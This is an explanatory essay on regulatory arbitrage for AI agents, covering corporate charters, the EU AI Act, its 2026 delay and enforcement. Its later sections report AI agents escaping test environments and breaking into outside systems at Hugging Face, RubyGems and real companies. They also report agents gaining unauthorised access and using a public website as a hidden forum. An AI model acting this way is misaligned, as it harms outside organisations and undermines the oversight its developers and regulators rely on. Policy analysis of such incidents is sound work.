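The internal affairs doctrine does not cover customers, workers or bystanders. When Tesla moved its charter to Texas, the federal safety standards for its cars stayed the same, and so did the law that applies if a Tesla injures somebody in Florida. New Jersey's law could not protect Standard Oil from the federal antitrust case that broke it up in 1911. A provider of AI agents that moves its charter from Delaware to Nevada would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements when serving European customers.

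Company law can affect safety indirectly, by exposing directors to lawsuits. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for having no system to monitor food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million. Such a claim would be harder to win in Nevada, which generally holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law. Where an AI company incorporates could therefore affect how closely its board watches for dangerous products.

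Winter's argument is also much weaker for safety. Shareholders can protect themselves from bad company law by paying less for the shares, but if an AI agent empties someone's bank account by mistake, that person never agreed to a price with the provider. If investors don't expect the company to pay for the damage, they may even prefer the laxer state.

### Delaware's conditions on OpenAI

Delaware has nonetheless used its power over charters to impose safety conditions on one AI developer. OpenAI began as a Delaware charity and later put its business in a company that the charity controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A charity's assets must serve its purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court to protect them. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could therefore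 have tried to block the plan. In October 2025 she announced that she would not object, on several conditions:

- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the charity's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
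- The chair of that committee can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its safety information.
- The charity appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release is considerable, and it covers customers in every country because it comes from the company's own structure. But the conditions include no test that a model must pass. A committee of OpenAI's own charity decides whether to halt a release, and most of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board at the time.

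These conditions and SB 21 came only seven months apart. Delaware loosened its rules for controlling owners, who could move their companies to another state, but made demands of a charity that could not move its assets without facing the attorney general. California's attorney general, who also had authority over those assets, obtained similar commitments. The contrast fits the theory that rules weaken when companies can leave, although different officials acted under different laws. Because this method depends on authority over charitable assets, it won't extend far. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, but it was never a charity, so the attorney general has no comparable power over it.

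### Companies run by software

States and small countries have also begun to compete for companies that software helps to run. In 2021 Wyoming created a form of LLC for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members make decisions through programs on a blockchain. The law allows an algorithm to manage the company, provided someone can update the program. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. It works with a private firm that handles registrations from abroad, much as it does for ships.

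In both places the legal person is the company, and the software is only its manager. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary LLC law could go further and allow a company with no human members. Someone would form an LLC, sign an agreement that it will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern suggests that two LLCs could own each other to avoid this. No court seems to have ruled on such an arrangement.

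Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in 2018 that competition for charters would keep states from closing this gap, because a state that investigates who controls its companies will lose business to one that doesn't. American policy has since moved in the direction LoPucki feared. A 2021 federal law required most small companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

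No jurisdiction appears to register AI agents as such, or to let an agent form a company in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI. Jurisdictions may have little business to compete for yet, since an agent can already sign contracts and make payments on behalf of the company that deploys it.

The more immediate danger is an ordinary LLC with very little money. If an agent run by a Marshall Islands company defrauds somebody in California, California law applies to the fraud, but the victim may win in court and find nothing to collect. Limited liability normally protects the company's owners, and courts usually apply the law of the place that chartered the company to decide when it does not.

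## Where an AI agent's operator can go to avoid a rule

A company that moves its charter from Delaware to Nevada must still obey the product laws of every place where it has customers. An AI agent has more parts to move, since the company that sells it, the computers it runs on and the model it uses can each be in a different country, and the operator can change one without changing the others.

Suppose a shop in Hamburg uses an AI agent to order its stock. A company registered in the Marshall Islands built the agent and sells it under its own name. The company uses a model from a developer in California and runs the agent on rented servers in Malaysia. If the company wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act, it could try changing any of these locations.

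### One agent in four countries

Under *Article 2*, the Act covers deployers located in the EU, so the shop has a deployer's duties wherever its agent came from. The Act would still apply if a sister company abroad ran the agent to place orders for a warehouse in Hamburg, because it also covers foreign providers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A private person who used the same agent to buy groceries would have no duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use, but the company selling the agent would still have duties.

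Registering in the Marshall Islands does not exempt that company from the Act, which covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If the company only resold an agent built by someone else, it would probably count as a distributor, which the law firm Freshfields calls a catch-all for anyone in the supply chain other than the provider or the importer.

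Moving the servers doesn't help the company avoid the rule either, since nothing in Article 2 depends on where they are. Malaysian law governs the current data centre, and Brazilian law would govern one in Brazil, but Article 2 would still apply to the sale in Germany.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model, which other firms can adapt to many tasks, is on the EU market as soon as someone sells a system containing it there, even if the developer supplied the model outside Europe. The Californian developer then counts as the model's provider, unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the company that built the agent becomes the model's provider as well, so the duty passes to a firm that would have to describe training it did not carry out. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will guide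 enforcement, and the Commission has had the power to fine model providers since August 2026.

| Link | Role under the AI Act | Does moving it avoid the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in Hamburg | Deployer | Only if nobody in the EU uses the agent's output |
| Seller in the Marshall Islands | Provider of the agent | No |
| Servers in Malaysia | None, if the host only rents out computers | No |
| Model from California | Provider of the model | Only if the developer excludes the EU, and then the seller takes on the duty |

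Even so, software that orders stock is probably not high-risk, so most of the Act's safety requirements would not apply to this agent, though they would apply to one that screened job applicants.

The words about output could also apply to businesses far outside the EU. Suppose a shop in Brazil uses the same agent, which emails an order to a supplier in Munich. The supplier uses that output in the EU, so the Act seems to cover the shop, which may never have thought about European law. However, *The EU AI Act’s extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, is narrower and refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. The difference matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can contact people in other countries without its user planning it.

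Even where the Act plainly applies, enforcing it can be hard. A Marshall Islands company with no staff or property in Europe could ignore a fine, leaving German authorities with only the shop to pursue, even though it didn't design the agent. Large developers are easier to reach because they have European revenue to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act may not have required the report, since Article 2 exempts testing of models that are not yet on the market.

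### Products that firms kept out of Europe

A firm that dislikes a rule can relocate and keep its customers, or withdraw from the market and give them up. Only relocation is regulatory arbitrage. Withdrawal leaves the rule in place and leaves residents without the product, though their government may weaken the rule if they miss the product badly enough.

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how it collected personal data for training and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about a month later. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, cites the withdrawal as a sign that large firms were already changing where they offered products because of regulation. But the dispute concerned privacy law, and OpenAI did not relocate.

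Apple has withheld AI features from Europe twice. In 2024 it held back its Apple Intelligence features, as DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* reported, and brought them to European iPhones the following year. In June 2026 it announced that Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Both times it blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. Siri AI will still be available on Macs in the EU, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). The AI Act applies to Macs as much as to iPhones, so it can't be the reason Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones.

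Apple opposes the rule on safety grounds. It says the DMA would force it to give rival assistants deep access to the phone without essential protections, and cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal data and change account settings. Apple offered to build an intermediary through which rivals could use the same features, and to launch Siri AI while phasing this in over 18 months. The Commission rejected both proposals, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, so its account of the risk deserves some caution. Markeviciute (2026) writes in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* that the delay turned a Brussels debate into a consumer issue.

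Meta's Muse can make purchases, like the agent in the example. It reached the EU on 7 December 2026, three months after its American launch. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse had reached Britain only two weeks earlier. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, so it can't explain most of the wait. European users choose what Muse may read in their accounts and can approve an email or purchase before it goes ahead, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

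In the case closest to a safety rule, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everybody, as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts. Anthropic did not move abroad to keep serving its foreign customers.

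### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus did relocate, but the rules it avoided by moving do not concern the safety of agents. Its agent writes code, researches markets and prepares budgets, and runs on Western companies' language models rather than its own. In July 2025 the company shut its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where its parent, Butterfly Effect, reincorporated. According to Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad.

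Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than any company, as if to stress that the corporate structure was irrelevant.

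According to a Beijing lawyer's reading in Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), China probably objected to an American rival acquiring technology developed largely in China, along with the engineers' skills and the underlying data. It probably also saw Manus's move from China to Singapore as an attempt to evade review. Chinese regulators judge a business by where its technology, people and data come from, which registering elsewhere doesn't change. By October Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. It had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

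So the one clear relocation of an agent company is weak evidence about whether firms flee safety requirements. It does show how much power a government can keep over a firm that has left, especially when it can reach the founders. A government that cared about safety could also make firms' access to its technology or investors depend on good behaviour, though few democracies could stop the founders from travelling.

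### Offshore AI, or better rules through competition

Lancieri and colleagues' model can account for all these cases. Within one country, it has four possible results: the government doesn't regulate, firms comply, some firms comply while others evade, or firms leave the market. Capture, where a government writes or enforces its rules to suit companies rather than citizens, can affect any of these results. They think the French developer Mistral achieved partial capture in the EU.

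When many governments and firms interact, the model again has four possible outcomes:

- Many local regimes: countries regulate as they like and tolerate some arbitrage, which works best if complying is cheap and firms gain little from selling one product everywhere.
- Harmonization: conflicting rules become so costly that governments align them, as competition authorities did to some extent with merger reviews.
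- The Brussels Effect: firms follow one large market's strict rule everywhere.
- Fragmentation: countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and firms must build separate products or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues forecast fragmentation with selective cooperation, and the Manus and Anthropic orders fit that forecast, since both governments put control of the technology ahead of trade. The model is less useful for predicting safety rules, because the same outcome can be good or bad for safety. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies will persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. Uniformly weak rules would look like the end of a race to the bottom, but lobbying in each country could produce them without governments competing.

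Nussbaum expects arbitrage on a much larger scale, modelled on offshore finance. In his example, a firm's home country forbids it from selling election misinformation in a neighbouring country. The firm sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data in a country with little privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Investigators would need help from every government involved.

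None of the moves described above looks like this. But a well-built offshore chain would be hard to see, and few countries have yet given agent companies binding safety rules that they would move to avoid. Nussbaum also argues that if shipowners can escape regulation with something as large and easy to track as a ship, it will be easier to do so with software. But the comparison leaves out the ports, which made the escape much less useful to owners of substandard ships.

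An article on Human Progress, a website that favours free markets, welcomes what Nussbaum fears, arguing that governments, like restaurants, serve people better when they have competitors. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. Such competition could do some good, because a country that offers quick incorporation and clear rules may push slower ones to improve without making anyone less safe.

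However, the article mainly praises low taxes, easy incorporation and public grants rather than lighter safety duties. Estonia is in the EU, so a provider that moved there would get Estonian tax rates but still have to follow the AI Act. The comparison with restaurants also fails when an agent can harm outsiders, because they didn't choose the country where its provider registered.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

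A government under pressure might keep its rules but exempt the firms it most fears losing. Every government wants model developers, whereas a shop in Hamburg that uses a model is unlikely to leave, so governments are tempted to place all the duties on firms that adapt or use models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) shows that doing so can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

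In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer moves first. Each adds some safety at a cost equal to a constant times the square of the amount, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. To see how a rule can backfire, take an equal split and some simple numbers. If the developer adds *x* and the specialist adds *y*, their payoffs are

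developer: 2(*x* + *y*) − *x*²

specialist: 2(*x* + *y*) − *y*².

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each add 1 to the product's safety, for a total of 2, because adding more would cost either firm more than it earned. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 1.8. The product already exceeds that minimum, but the rule lowers its safety to 1.8, because the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole amount. The developer earns more than before, and the specialist earns almost nothing.

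| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| At least 1.8 from the specialist's product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| At least 1.5 from the developer and 3 from the product | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The last row shows the model's more hopeful result, in which a rule binds both firms and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm would be willing to add more safety if it could be sure that the other would too, and the rule gives them that assurance. A strict rule on the specialist alone, such as a minimum of 2.2, can also make the product safer than before.

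The main weakness in applying this model to agents is its assumption that revenue rises with safety. If an agent mostly harms strangers, customers may pay nothing extra for a safe one. The developer would then add no safety, so a rule for the specialist could not make it add less. Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

Still, the arrangement it warns about exists. American states have concentrated on applications of AI in areas such as employment and insurance rather than the underlying models, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. The EU places duties on both, but under the Commission's guidelines, the Marshall Islands company bears all of these duties if the Californian developer excludes the EU. A developer could write that exclusion into its licence and perhaps do little to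 stop the agent from being sold in Germany.

### Who could inspect an agent

Ports could inspect ships because a ship had to enter one to deliver its cargo. For the Hamburg shop's agent, the equivalent would be a business that the agent can't avoid and that German or European authorities can give orders to.

The Californian developer can refuse service to the agent, as long as the agent calls the developer's model over the internet, and the Malaysian cloud host can shut the agent down. Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology firms responsible for policing AI, as they made banks responsible for detecting money laundering, though he concedes that this may not work very well. But a host can usually see how much computing a customer buys more easily than what the customer's agent is doing, and Germany has no direct authority over a Malaysian data centre.

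If the company instead builds its agent on a model that anyone can download, no developer can cut off its access. It can run the agent on its own machines, without a cloud host, if the model is small enough. The largest downloadable models need hardware that few small businesses own, so hosts would keep some control over how those models are used.

App stores are easier for European authorities to reach, and Apple and Google already decide which apps most phones can run. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes how the company that controls a phone's operating system also controls which AI services can compete on it. This control makes the company a powerful inspector, but it isn't neutral because it sells its own assistant. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to limit this power. An agent that works through a website doesn't need an app store, and neither does a downloaded model installed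 on a desktop computer.

Websites could require an agent to prove who operates it, but they have less reason to do so than ports have to inspect ships. A wreck can damage the port's own coast, whereas a supplier that turns away an agent loses an order. An agent can also use an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to distinguish from a person. An operator who runs a downloaded model can remove any feature that would make the agent identify itself.

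Payment networks look like the most promising place to enforce a rule on a purchasing agent. The shop's bank is in Germany, must already check its customers for money laundering, and handles the payment whichever model placed the order, including a downloaded one. But the bank can't tell from a payment whether anyone tested the agent, and if the shop gives the agent its card details, the order looks like any other. A payment check also wouldn't catch an agent that causes harm without spending money.

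Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose in confidence how they trained and tested them. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. Penalizing customers would let the government reach foreign developers, and it could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Customers' software might have to check the registration every time it called the model.

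Agents would have their own register. If the law held the user or developer responsible for what an agent did, each registration would name that person or business, much as a company's registration shows claimants where to send legal papers. Hadfield also considers letting agents own property and be sued themselves, in which case they would need assets or insurance. People who dealt with an agent would have to check its registration, and the government could revoke it if the agent broke the law. The shop's supplier in Munich could then at least find out who is behind an order, though the Marshall Islands company might still have no money to pay a claim.

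The effect of a registration requirement would depend on which registers a country accepted. Germany would have a market-access rule if it accepted only agents on a German or EU register, but if it accepted every country's register, a small state could sell lenient registrations, as some states do for ships. Hadfield's proposal is closer to a market-access rule, because a model or agent must register to take part in a country's market.

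Downloadable models are the hardest case for the model register, because a government that suspends a model's registration cannot recall the copies. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it downloads for internal use, and notes that open models were too small to meet the proposed registration threshold. That has looked less reassuring since around July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after the American order against Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that American export controls can't keep the most advanced AI from reaching other countries.

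European law also regulates open models more lightly. The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or have special transparency duties. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less. The original developer may then legally remain the provider even though it has no control over the altered copy.

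A register of agents would work better, because the supplier in Munich would check who is responsible for the agent rather than which model it runs on. But the shop could still give an unregistered agent the password to the shop's account with the supplier. The supplier would then see an order from a familiar customer and have no reason to check.

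## The European Union: the AI Act and its 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who serves European customers, so a provider can't escape it by moving. The earlier games suggest that the EU could therefore be strict without much harm to itself. But on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start, a new regulation postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The delay looks like a step in a race to the bottom, because European politicians had worried for years about falling behind the United States in AI. The official explanation is that the technical standards weren't ready.

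### How the Act reaches agents

The Act became law in 2024, before businesses used agents widely, and has no separate category for them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents fit this definition. Fitting it brings few duties by itself, and a provider's duties depend mainly on the agent's purpose and the model it runs on.

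An agent is high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in one of eight sensitive areas, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications and scoring people for credit as examples of high-risk uses. An agent sold to rank job applicants is therefore high-risk, while the Hamburg shop's purchasing agent probably isn't, even if the two run identical software.

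General assistants fit this scheme awkwardly. If a provider sells an agent for general office work and a customer uses it to rank job applicants, the customer can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the customer with all the duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

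The developer of an agent's underlying model has duties regardless of the agent's purpose. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. They affect more agents than the high-risk rules do, because nearly every agent now runs on a general-purpose model, but they govern the model rather than what a business lets the agent do. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, thereby promising to report cyber incidents and reassess risks after serious ones.

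Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must design its system so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark the content it generates. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should learn that the caller is software. These duties cost very little to meet and don't limit what the agent may do.

### Is the Act suited to agents?

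Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. They argue that it assumes a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility neatly among the people involved. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Such losses built up over many small decisions and can't be traced to any single output. The Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and consistency, are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent does its job. Its rules on human oversight are also hard to apply to a system that people buy so that they don't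 have to supervise it.

Running a vending machine isn't a high-risk use, so the Act's performance requirements wouldn't apply to it. The vending machine is therefore a better example of a gap in coverage than of a bad test. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the code of practice requires extensive precautions against misuse, so the rules are stronger for models than for the agents built on them.

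The Commission says its powers are sufficient. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This addresses the criticism that the Act stops applying at the moment of sale, but not the complaint about agents, most of which face no rules on testing or oversight because they aren't sold for high-risk uses.

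### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The postponement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Other sources give different dates, including the European Parliament's own timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026 and which dates the adoption to 29 May.

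| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
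| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some agents the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk requirements don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its provider later changes the design significantly, and the delay moved this cut-off too. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same product unchanged, so a recruitment agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers update agents constantly, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't say how much change is enough.

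The Omnibus also loosened some rules permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that help them learn. AI in machinery moves to a separate machinery law, for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, get simpler paperwork. But the articles that require logs, human oversight and a way to stop a high-risk system are unchanged, except that they will apply later.

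Other parts are stricter. The new ban covers AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, became solely responsible for most agents whose provider also developed the underlying model. This partly addresses Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism of how enforcement was divided between the Office and national authorities. The Office now oversees OpenAI's own agents, while national authorities still oversee an agent that a small company builds on OpenAI's model.

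A government racing to attract providers would be unlikely to strengthen their regulator in the same law. The new ban is weaker evidence against a race, because few governments compete for companies that make such images.

### Did competition cause the delay?

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the high-risk requirements into technical standards. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without one, a company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, for example, and may not learn that it was wrong until a regulator tells it. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality,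 and were still working on the rest.

Both deadlines passed before the Commission proposed any delay, so the missing standards were not an excuse that somebody thought of afterwards. The official documents do change their emphasis, though:

- November 2025: the proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), came with an explanatory memorandum. The European Commission began it with a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. But the proposal also tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates.
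- May 2026: Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on a text. Parliament's announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduces, justified the new deadlines by the need for standards and support measures, and by the wish to avoid legal uncertainty.
- July 2026: the final regulation blames late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together would have raised companies' costs. It mentions competitiveness in a different recital, about companies that must follow the AI Act and product safety law at the same time.

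The official reason for the delay has weak points. A provider can legally comply without a harmonised standard, so the duties could have started on time, at a higher cost. The regulation also cites the lack of "common specifications" and guidance, which the Commission itself is responsible for writing. Missing standards also can't explain the permanent changes, such as the softer duty to train staff.

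The competitiveness argument is most associated with Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In a 2024 report for the Commission, he argued that European companies were falling behind in technology, partly because of burdensome regulation. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission said there would be no pause, but by November it was proposing one. In between, Draghi had called for a pause in September and the standards bodies had missed their second deadline, so the timing fits both the competitiveness argument and the late standards as explanations.

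Even if Draghi and the executives persuaded the Commission, this would not amount to a race between jurisdictions. The Act's high-risk duties bind American and European sellers alike, so postponing them gives European companies no advantage over foreign rivals in Europe. The delay does save them money, which is reason enough to lobby, and a European company with most of its customers at home saves more in proportion to its sales. None of the regulation's recitals mentions another country's looser rules. By contrast, when the Commission postponed the trading rules for banks, it cited American delays. If the United States had kept strict AI rules, the European standards would still have been late and companies would still have complained about the cost.

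Vice-President JD Vance put pressure on European governments in February 2025, when he warned them against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Donald Trump's more specific threat of "substantial" tariffs came too late to explain the Omnibus. He made it after the EU fined Google in July 2026, The Next Web reports. By then Parliament and the Council had approved the delay, and the fine was under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The delay also matches the American demand poorly, because the EU began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, and those rules matter most to the big American AI companies. A disagreement over AI in regulated products held up the negotiations in April 2026, according to Mondaq. That sounds more like an argument among European industries and their regulators than a response to Washington.

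Late standards are probably enough to explain the postponement. Worry about competitiveness made a delay easier to accept, and it explains the simpler paperwork better than the late standards do. It may also explain why the Commission chose to wait for the standards bodies rather than write its own specifications, although the documents don't show this.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus but, unlike most safety campaigners, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. This is a little harsh, since machinery makers did get a lasting change, but it is about right for agents. A company that sells a recruitment agent will face the same requirements in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026, and they will suit agents no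 better. If the EU's aim was to compete for AI business, it offered companies very little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For its first year the AI Office could do little more than talk to model providers about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines for model providers run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

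These powers should make providers answer requests faster, because a provider that blocks an evaluation now risks a fine for that alone. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how providers protect their models from attack, monitor them after release and let outsiders test them. The Commission didn't name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

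In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the requests to two incidents in which agents hacked outside organisations. One was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face during a test in July. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

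In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not an earlier one. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers made this public in September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. The company also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

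It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law. The duty to report was already in force in May, although the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

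In September the Commission publicly warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, which a regulator hoping to attract companies through lax enforcement would be unlikely to do. But warnings are easy to issue, and a better test will be whether the Commission fines a large American provider while Washington is threatening tariffs.

### Agents that cause harm during testing

Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has had an AI test affect outside systems. In September 2026 it disclosed that a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of three real companies by using information from the internet and guessing passwords. According to Soares, the model treated these systems as part of the exercise. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies in cases like this, where nobody has sold the agent.

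The doubt arises because the Act is written like a product safety law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. The exemption for testing before a product reaches the market adds to the doubt. The Commission responds that the duties on an advanced model begin with its training.

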